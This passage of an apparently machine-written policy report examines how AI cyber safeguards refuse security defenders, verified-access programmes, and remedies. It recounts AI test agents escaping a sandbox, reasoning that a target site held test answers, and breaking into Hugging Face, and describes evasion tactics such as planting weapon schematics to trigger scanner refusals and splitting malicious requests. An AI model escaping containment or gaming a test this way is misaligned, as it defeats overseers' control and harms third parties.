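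The second row is more informative because it shows that removing the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, as Daybreak Blue does, raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. On these requests, the model refuses nearly everything the filters would have stopped. This is consistent with the finding that filters account for 99.5% of refusals, because a filter that acts first hides whether the model would also have refused. Removing the filters helps only with requests the model would answer. OpenAI's figures for Astra showed that Daybreak Blue made a very large difference to that model on proofs of concept.

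Refusals also persist in the specialised models, even for people OpenAI has approved. GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete more than two-fifths of the requests, and security researchers complained about it. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Why "under 5% of sessions" says little about defenders

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of Fable 5 sessions combines the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). It is also an average across all users, and perhaps very few of them are defenders.

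Suppose that 2% of all sessions involve security work. If the safeguards block half of these, they add only one percentage point to the overall rate, because half of 2% is 1%. In general, if a share *s* of sessions is security work, the overall rate is

*s* × (rate for security sessions) + (1 − *s*) × (rate for other sessions).

With *s* at 2% and a rate of 3% for other sessions, the overall rate changes very little whatever happens to defenders.

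| Security sessions with a block | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 4.9% |

All three cases are consistent with Anthropic's statement. In this example, the safeguards could interrupt every security session and the company could still truthfully report a figure under 5%. The statement would limit the rate for defenders only if security work made up more than 5% of sessions. If it made up 10%, for example, the safeguards could interrupt at most half of it. Anthropic hasn't published what share of sessions is security work.

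Outside tests suggest that the rate for security work was indeed far above the average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, ran a broad mix of tasks before launch and saw fallbacks on about 8%, mostly on science questions. The two results are compatible, because a test with few security questions will produce few security refusals.

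*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found a similar problem in medicine, with refusal rates well above 5% on ordinary questions, including the anatomy and pharmacology that students learn for exams. The safeguards were meant for dangerous biology, but the researchers couldn't tell from outside whether the published classifier or something else had caused the refusals. Anthropic updated the biology safeguards in August, after these tests.

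Sessions are also a crude measure, because one with a single fallback counts the same as one in which every request fails. Defenders who learn that Fable 5 won't help them may stop asking, which would lower the reported rate without making the model more useful to them.

### Has anyone measured refusals before and after an incident?

None of these studies sent the same security prompts to the same model before and after a political incident. The student study looked at models from 2024 and had no later round, and *CyberDualEval* recorded one run per model. Anthropic's statements come closest, but they give no rate for the extra benign coding requests that its July classifier flagged. Anthropic did publish a before-and-after comparison for biology, but it followed the loosening of a restriction that no incident had prompted.

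GPT-5.6 Terra refused 6 of the 157 safer proofs of concept, while the later GPT-6.1 Terra refused all of them. OpenAI could have tightened its safeguards because its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, but the later model may also be more capable. OpenAI evidently hadn't made every older model this strict by the time of the test. If the test took place after July, as seems likely, the results fit the view that tightening comes with new models somewhat better than the view that incidents drive it.

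Outsiders had little chance to collect a baseline refusal rate for Fable 5 because the model was available for only three days before its suspension. The security questions that Vals AI used wouldn't have helped much either. If a model already refuses nearly all of them, a stricter classifier can't raise the rate by much. The July classifier mainly affected routine coding and debugging, so a useful test would have needed many ordinary programming requests, including some for security fixes.

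Such a test would need only about 1,000 prompts on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 8%, or fewer if it used the same prompts both times. The tester would have to keep the model version and account type the same. They would also have to run the prompts on a model from a competitor that had no incident, because otherwise an industry-wide change could look like one company's response to pressure.

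## Who bears the cost when security requests are refused?

Refusal rates count every refusal equally, but the harm from a refusal depends on what the user can do next. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face ran into refusals while investigating a break-in. It still finished the analysis within hours because it could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, which many defenders couldn't have done.

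### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

The break-in began as an OpenAI test of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block risky cyber work because it wanted to see the models' full abilities. The models worked in a closed environment, where an internal server supplied any software packages they needed.

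From 8 July, AI agents running on these models used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and uploaded a dataset that made the company's servers reveal secrets. Later, they got the servers to run the agents' commands. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live service and copied four private code repositories.

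Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network three days later and told Hugging Face on 20 July.

### What the refusals cost Hugging Face

To learn what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's control channel, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said this happened because the safeguards can't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

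The company then ran the analysis on its own infrastructure using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face didn't name the providers, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) refers only to unnamed frontier models. Anthropic's July policy lists incident response as benign, so a refusal by a Claude model would have been a mistake by that standard. It would be an understandable mistake, since exploit code looks the same in a victim's log as in an attacker's notes.

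Hugging Face's losses from the refusals are easy to overstate. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) claims that switching models delayed the response. Some delay is likely, but Hugging Face's own post doesn't mention one. The days saved by using AI are relative to working without it, so they don't measure the harm from the refusals. They are closer to a rough estimate of what a team would lose if every available model refused. Hugging Face also benefited from the switch, because no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems.

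The same refusal can harm some teams more than others. Suppose a hosted model could analyse an attack log in 4 hours, but it refuses the request from three different teams.

| What the team does next | Time to switch | Time for the analysis | Delay from the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an open-weight model it has already tested | 1 hour | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Rents an open-weight model it has never used | 12 hours | 5 hours | 13 hours |
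| Does the work by hand | None | 72 hours | 68 hours |

A count of refusals would treat these three cases as the same, although one team loses 34 times as much time as another. Hugging Face's situation was probably close to the first row, since its business is hosting open models, which also gives it a reason to recommend them. Its post advises defenders to have an open model ready before an incident, but adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

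### Large companies with vetted access

Some large companies have had early access to the strongest models, and their results suggest what other defenders are missing. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks reports finding 75 bugs with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with the 5 to 10 it usually finds in a month. Microsoft found 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication with a system that uses several models.

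Both companies sell security products and have reason to advertise such results. A first search with a new tool also tends to find flaws that are years old, so Palo Alto's rate may not last. Even so, the figures suggest that companies without access miss flaws they would otherwise find, and counts of refusals don't include those missed flaws.

However, size doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the break-in. A big company that is refused can usually try another provider, host its own model or assign more staff.

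### Small firms and freelancers

Small firms have the same alternatives in principle, but Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, describes them as hard to use. Buying the processors to run a large model can take months, and few security teams have people who can operate one. Renting dedicated capacity avoids buying hardware, but that capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity may come with the filters the firm wanted to avoid. A firm could also keep using a hosted model and send only the refused requests to a smaller model of its own, but it would then have to maintain two systems.

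Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in companies worrying about this. But readers of Hugging Face's post raised the same worry. One asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be "enough" for a team without expensive hardware. Another replied that four small desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2. Neither gave test results, so it's unclear how well a small firm could manage during a real attack.

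A small firm whose security request is refused is more likely to lose time because it has no other model ready than to be stopped by the cost of running one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. If the firm rents the model from another company, it also has to send that company the data from its breach.

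Complaints from individual developers show how refusals affect people who don't think of themselves as security specialists. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry post by a product engineer who asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements to their own product. The tool found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. Under Anthropic's policy this looks like a false refusal, though it did little harm because an engineer can write one line by hand.

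In a more serious case from the same post, Claude refuses to help the engineer find out whether someone could adapt a newly public exploit to attack the product. That refusal is probably a policy block, since Anthropic means to stop exploit development. The engineer could apply for verified access, but objects to waiting several business days, providing an identity document and losing any exemption from data storage.

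That last condition could be even harder on freelancers. A penetration tester whose contract forbids storing the client's data with an outside company might have to choose between honoring the contract and using the less restricted model. No good figures exist on how many freelancers face this choice, or on how many hours or how much money any of these groups lose.

### Students, maintainers and defenders abroad

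Models refused about one in eight requests from students in the American cyber defence competition, but those models were from 2024. A refused student loses practice and perhaps a place in the rankings, but the systems at stake belong to a competition. Textbooks and open-weight models can replace much of the help. However, students have unusual difficulty being believed. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that attackers were posing as students and researchers to get past safeguards, which gives providers a reason to doubt people who truthfully say they are students.

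Open-source maintainers have probably recovered more than most groups since the summer. They have their projects' source code, and since September anyone has been able to use Anthropic's public Fable models to search source code for flaws. Checking a flaw that someone else reports is harder, because the standard versions of the leading models still refuse most requests to demonstrate a flaw. If companies with vetted access now find flaws many times faster, maintainers could receive more reports than they can check by hand.

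Defenders outside the US can lose access however harmless their requests are. The June export order was aimed at foreign users, and in September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Open-weight models are the obvious substitute because anyone can download them, but new ones may not be available to everyone at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used. Researchers were testing it as an open-weight model by the autumn, so the restriction may have been brief.

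### Researchers who build attacks

People who write exploits for a living are refused the most, and outsiders disagree about whether they count as defenders. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article that credits noworries.news as its source, collects several of their complaints.

Chris Anley of NCC Group makes the best case for security testers. A suspected flaw may be impossible to reach in practice or depend on a rare configuration, so testers can hardly confirm it is dangerous without trying to exploit it. They also need a working attack to check that the patch stops it. A tester who can't get this help from a model has to build the attack by hand or tell the client less.

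The case against refusing is weaker for Crowdfense, a company that buys and sells exploits. Its technical director, Paolo Stagno, says his colleagues use hosted models mainly to work out how programs function, and that they use local systems to look for flaws and write exploits. A buyer may use such an exploit to spy on someone, and the software's maker may never hear of the flaw. A refusal that slows this work may protect more people than it harms.

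Stagno also works locally for confidentiality. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and its value depends on nobody else learning of it. So Crowdfense would have good reason to keep that work off hosted models even if the models never refused its requests.

### Are refusals driving defenders to Chinese models?

Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, argues in the same account that American providers are pushing law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models, especially the GLM family. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, reports a similar fear after the Hugging Face break-in and notes that GLM-5.2 had risen rapidly in the usage charts of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

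Those charts cover all kinds of work, and GLM-5.2 was cheaper as well as more permissive. Hugging Face clearly switched because of refusals, and Thompson says others have. But nobody has separated the customers who left because of refusals from those who wanted lower prices or more privacy.

Defenders who switch to GLM-5.2 seem to lose little on some tasks. Axios reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about as good as leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, rated the model lower, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Both results can be right, because finding an obscure flaw may need a newer model than reading a log does.

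A substitute model can also introduce new risks. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) describes a test of Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the instructions said it was for a US defence contractor. For example, if 10% of its programs would normally have a serious flaw, about 12% would have one under those instructions. Hugging Face used a different model, and used it to analyse logs rather than write code, but a defender who uses a model like Qwen3-Coder to write patches should check them carefully. Running the model in-house keeps data from leaking to its developer but doesn't prevent flaws in the code it writes.

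Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that the safeguards give foreign competitors an opening. He thinks US companies should respond by controlling who gets which abilities rather than simply removing the safeguards.

### Do attackers really pay nothing?

Cisco Talos argues that refusals slow defenders while "the adversary pays none of this penalty". WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* similarly argues that refusals stop few determined attackers but reliably obstruct defence. WWT, which sells security services, points out that the Hugging Face attacker never had to get past a commercial provider's safeguards. But that was only because the attacker was OpenAI's own test, so the case shows little about how criminals get their models.

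The security expert Bruce Schneier, a more independent source, makes a version of this argument in Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. He argues that smaller open models can match the leading ones when people build better software around them, and that any remaining American lead is a few months. He also says that an open model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can't have guardrails. This is slightly overstated, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had some safeguards. But those safeguards still allowed agents to develop exploits, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

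Providers' threat reports show many attackers working hard to keep using hosted models, which they would have little reason to do if they could easily replace them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and route their traffic through intermediaries, because Google disables the accounts it catches. Some tell Gemini, Google's model, to act as a security auditor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes another Google investigation into Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit that its sellers advertised as self-hosted AI but that ran on commercial models, including Gemini.

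Refusals can also slow an attacker without stopping them. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop tools for stealing passwords. The model refused direct requests for malicious code, so the operator asked for harmless-looking components and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long this took. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation, so a ban by one provider may interrupt only one part.

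The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. The cyber attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That fits the idea that strict safeguards keep attackers away, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

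The safeguards on the older models didn't prevent serious harm. One French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media organisations. A Russian espionage group used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but some attackers used stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a customer's account. The activist worked entirely on stolen keys for a month, and affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks. The victim pays for the attacker's use, and the attacker's traffic looks like the victim's.

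Another group, whose members spoke Russian, stole an AI company's keys to several providers' models and used them in further attacks. Its main goal was a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, but never reached the model. Buying access on the black market is also risky. One gang of resellers secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their Claude credentials.

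Safeguards therefore do hinder attackers, who lose time and accounts and fail in some attempts. But attackers can reduce these losses by stealing keys and lying about who they are, which law-abiding defenders won't do. They can also choose when to attack and test their models beforehand. A defender may not discover that a model refuses until the attack has begun, unless the team has prepared for it as Hugging Face recommends.

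AI providers' threat reports can't show how many attackers have already switched to self-hosted models. A provider sees only misuse of its own models, so someone running GLM-5.2 on their own hardware never appears in its records. Cisco Talos says that state-sponsored attackers moved to self-hosted models after being banned by providers, but gives no figures. Axios reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't prove that the attackers used an open-weight model, because open-source agents can also run on closed models. Several attackers in Anthropic's report, for example, ran freely available attack software on Claude.

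Open-weight models also limit how much refusals hinder both attackers and defenders. An attacker who can replace a hosted model with an open one that is four months behind loses at most the effort of switching and whatever those four months of progress would have added. The same is true of a well-prepared defender. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting defenders while attackers have capable alternatives creates a disadvantage that will grow as open models improve. That is true for defenders who can't switch, but better open models make refusals matter less to those who can.

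### Refusals that attackers cause on purpose

Some attackers try to use AI safeguards to hide malware. CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it* (2026) describes a Google finding that UNC6780, a criminal group that attacks software supply chains, pasted biological and nuclear weapon schematics into the comments of its malware. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but an AI security scanner reads them along with the code. The group hoped the scanner's model would refuse to process the schematics and so never examine the malware.

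Whether this works depends on what the scanner does after a refusal. If it passes any file that the model didn't flag, the malware gets through. If it holds the file for human review, the planted text draws attention to the program the attackers wanted to hide. A defender can also strip out the comments before the model sees the code, though an attacker could then put the text somewhere harder to remove. There is no figure for how often the trick has succeeded.

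Verified access for security work may not help here, because the planted text concerns biological and nuclear weapons and could trigger safeguards that such access leaves in place. A scanner can avoid this problem by sending refused files to a local model, provided that model doesn't refuse them too.

Defenders can sometimes learn from a refusal as well. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security software vendor CrowdStrike, proposes a method in which defenders treat a model's guardrails as a clue that something may be wrong in what they are examining. The clue does not explain the flaw, and an attacker with the same model and code could also notice where the model refuses.

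## Can verified access and better rules spare defenders the cost?

Verified access is meant to spare defenders from refusals by checking who they are in advance and relaxing the safeguards on their accounts. OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program followed in April.

### Joining OpenAI's programme

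For Daybreak access, an individual needs a paid ChatGPT plan and a physical security key, a small sign-in device that a thief can't copy remotely. The applicant then goes through an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18, doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and gives no target time for a decision.

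Organisations apply separately. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says they may have to describe their security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which probably favours well-known companies.

The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November and requires further approval.

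OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares access levels using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write a proof-of-concept exploit. With trusted access, the same model wrote one but wouldn't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do both. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate the policy but don't show how reliably the models follow it.

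Even with trusted access, GPT-5.5's safeguards were meant to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. Members may use the programme only on systems they own or have permission to test.

Joining doesn't entitle a member to zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Customers have to arrange that separately, and those who have it must set up another OpenAI system, Private Safety Processing, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

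### Joining Anthropic's programme

Anthropic has offered three tiers since October. They cover its Opus and Sonnet models and Mythos, the version of its strongest model with fewer safeguards.

| Tier | Main work it unlocks | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
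| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual shows a photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. An organisation gives its registration details and confirms that it protects its accounts, for example by replacing API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. These rules address a real problem, since one attacker in Anthropic's threat report used stolen keys for a month.

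Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without such a credential, it needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and proof of recent work. A self-employed tester can't meet the two-tester rule, so would need a credential in their firm's name. Firms must also confirm that they run background checks and control their staff's devices.

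No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. The first approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second, which takes about a week.

Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, unless they already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the period at 30 days for its strongest models. By default, no employee can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers may read them when an automated system flags something. Anthropic says it needs the records because some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt until one gets through.

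### From 50 partners to individual bug hunters

Anthropic first tried restricted access on a much smaller scale. On 7 April it gave an early version of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Fixing them was slower. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects to open-source maintainers, who had confirmed patches for 97, or 6%. Many of those reports were probably only weeks old, so the share may have risen since. Even so, the figures suggest that better tools for finding flaws help defenders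 little until somebody has time to fix what they find.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its results, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's later tests partly support him. The model behind Fable 5.1 found flaws about as often as Opus 5 did, although it was far better at writing exploits.

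In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at about 200 and says Anthropic didn't name the new ones. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing's 200 or so members are about one in a thousand.

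The US export order interrupted this expansion ten days later. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a different approach the company tried in August. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. It returned a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but customers could not instruct the model directly. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

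Under the October tiers, an independent bug hunter with a paid plan can apply to use Mythos 5.1 directly. Six months earlier, Anthropic had limited the model's predecessor to about 50 organisations. However, individuals can get only Defense Access, which is narrower than the Specialized Access Anthropic gave existing Glasswing members without making them reapply.

Neither company has published a recent membership figure for its verification programme. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company was expanding to "thousands" of verified individuals and "hundreds" of teams. Most of the published results come from the providers. OpenAI's own staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel, the core of the system. One partner, SpecterOps, reported that in under a day the model finished some research that earlier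 models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort.

### Who decides which defenders are strong?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that the two companies now help decide which security firms can compete. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A firm that gets a better model before its rivals can find more flaws and sell better products, and the provider earns money from the arrangement.

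OpenAI says it relies on objective checks such as identity verification. It wrote in April that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That is a good principle, but OpenAI still writes the criteria, and its support staff can't overturn a rejection.

Early partners did get a head start. In August Anthropic was already working with chosen security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. In October other companies could only register interest. By December Anthropic was accepting applications for some defensive products, but not for any that let customers prompt the model.

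Both companies expect to reach many smaller organisations through security vendors. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners including Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike, which use the models on their customers' behalf. This suits a hospital with no staff to run such a model, but a small security firm that competes with those partners would have to buy help from a rival or get its own approval.

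Small teams don't always wait longest, however, since Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access applies to individuals and large companies alike. Limited access is a bigger disadvantage for them, because penetration testing requires the Red Team tier, which is slower and involves paperwork. OpenAI has also offered defenders $1 billion in credits, but these don't help applicants who can't pass the checks.

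Defenders outside the US face extra obstacles. Anthropic considers a country's laws and the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This caution is reasonable, because a foreign government could use the same access for attacks. But an honest defender has little control over where they live, and the countries that providers exclude may have some of the hospitals that most need help.

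### The risks of proving who you are

Verification creates records that attackers and governments may want. A leaked file could link a researcher's passport to their work on exploits, which is especially worrying in countries where the law on security research is unclear. Retained conversations may also describe unfixed flaws.

A verified account is valuable to attackers too, because whoever steals it faces fewer blocks. Security keys and short-lived credentials reduce the risk of theft but add work for small teams. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key for an OpenAI account may lose the account permanently.

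Members can also take on legal risk. Under OpenAI's terms, a customer whose use of trusted access breaks the programme's rules must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A large company can insure against such a claim more easily than a five-person testing firm.

Anthropic's main answer to the retention problem is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer-controlled storage it announced in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how the records can stay under the customer's encryption keys while automated systems search them across many sessions for signs of misuse or stolen credentials. Any warning goes to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversation.

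A bank that can't let outsiders see its clients' files could therefore use a strong model while someone still watches for misuse. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to assign people to review the alerts. The system is much better at catching a thief or a rogue employee than a dishonest customer, who could ignore the alerts, so Anthropic still has to choose its customers carefully.

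Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, and doesn't charge for it, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. The system still wasn't generally available in early December, and nothing suggests that it will soon help a freelancer whose contract forbids outside storage.

### Refusals after approval

Approved defenders still get refusals. In August, when OpenAI introduced the two Daybreak tiers, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. In the Android tests, which took place before the October tiers, Opus 5 also refused often, even though the researchers had Anthropic's verified access. Anthropic warns that members may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

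Some of these refusals come from incorrect settings. A member of OpenAI's programme who uses GPT-6.1 Terra through the API has to request Daybreak access explicitly, or the standard safeguards apply. At Anthropic, an administrator usually has to assign the new access to particular staff or projects. A large company probably has someone who can fix the settings, but a volunteer maintainer may conclude that the programme doesn't work.

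Other refusals result from the provider's choices. Daybreak Blue greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's refusals in OpenAI's tests, but by late November Blue members were getting the model's standard safeguards. OpenAI directed them to the less capable GPT-6 Sol or Luna for fewer refusals, and says it is working to relax Astra's safeguards for them.

Accounts of the application process vary widely. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher says that Anthropic approved them instantly but OpenAI rejected them, although they had passed its identity check. Support staff said they could not help. OpenAI later admitted to a fault in its verification process and, while correcting it, removed access from some Blue members,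 who had to reapply with no guarantee of success. There is no evidence that the two problems were connected, but in both cases people lacked access despite having done what OpenAI asked.

### Judging the request instead of the person

Some defenders will never join a verification programme, so the rules for ordinary users matter as well. Linder and colleagues' framework for judging requests by their technical content could improve those rules. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the security company Irregular, explains the framework. Experts rate a request as low, moderate or high on each of five parameters.

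Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a model to scan the shop's source code for flaws and suggest fixes. The ratings below are one plausible result, not Irregular's own.

| Parameter | What the expert considers | Plausible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Low, because an attacker would still have to exploit the flaw |
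| Offensive risk | How much harm an attacker could do with the answer, and how likely it is | Low, because few people use the shop |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | Moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer would improve security | High |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this | High |

Irregular's example of a very strict policy allows a request only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. Even that policy would allow this scan. The shopkeeper wouldn't have to prove that they own the code, because the ratings would be the same for anyone who sent it.

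The same policy works badly for more important software. If the code belonged to a library that runs on millions of servers, an undiscovered flaw could do far more damage. The risk would then be moderate or high, and the model would refuse. But finding and fixing that flaw would also protect far more people. A better policy would weigh the risk against the benefit instead of setting a fixed limit on risk. Irregular says that policies can use all five parameters in more complex ways, and that the strict policy would probably block many useful requests.

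The framework would also be hard to scale. Experts currently rate requests by hand, but a provider with millions of users would need a classifier to do it, which would bring back the false positives.

Anthropic already judges content to some extent, since its public Fable models scan source code but not compiled programs. A provider could use rules like this to decide what everyone may do, and keep identity checks for requests too risky to allow for everyone.

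### Help during an attack

Verification is too slow for an emergency. When AI models refused to analyse its attack log, Hugging Face finished the work within hours using another model, so even verification within Anthropic's two-day target would have come too late. Providers recommend that defenders apply before they need access, but many small organisations don't plan their incident response in advance.

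One remedy would be a temporary pass that lets an organisation's administrator relax some safeguards for, say, 72 hours. The provider could confirm in advance only that the organisation is real. Attackers would invent emergencies to get the same help, so the pass should cover reading logs and analysing malware but not writing exploits. A person could check afterwards how the organisation had used the pass.

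A verified-access pass for incident responders would have to be very easy to get, and even then a classifier that could recognise a victim's log would be better. It would help every responder, including those who have never heard of the pass. Anthropic classes incident response as a benign use that anyone should be able to ask about. The countries that control exports of intrusion software took a similar view when they exempted incident response from their controls.

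Appeals are more useful for correcting the system than for helping someone during an attack. Anthropic currently lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days with better evidence. A fairer process would have a second person review disputed rejections and give a reason. But a detailed reason could teach impostors how to pass, so a provider might have to state only the type of evidence that was missing.

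### Publishing what safeguards cost

Providers could make these remedies easier to judge by publishing how often their safeguards refuse legitimate security work. It is hard to tell which requests are legitimate, but providers have already checked who their verified members are. A provider could run its public classifier on those members' requests without letting it block any, and count how many it would have blocked.

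Suppose verified members send 50,000 requests in a month, and the provider's public policy allows 40,000 of them. If the public classifier would have blocked 3,000 of those 40,000, the false refusal rate for this group is 7.5%. Blocks on the other 10,000 requests would be policy blocks, and the provider should report them separately.

Verified members probably do more advanced work than most defenders, so this rate might overstate the rate for ordinary users. The count would also miss members who keep no records. But if the provider repeated it before and after each change to its safeguards, outsiders could see whether an incident had made things worse. The provider should also publish the share of harmful requests its safeguards miss, because otherwise it could get a good score by blocking almost nothing.

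### A date for reconsidering

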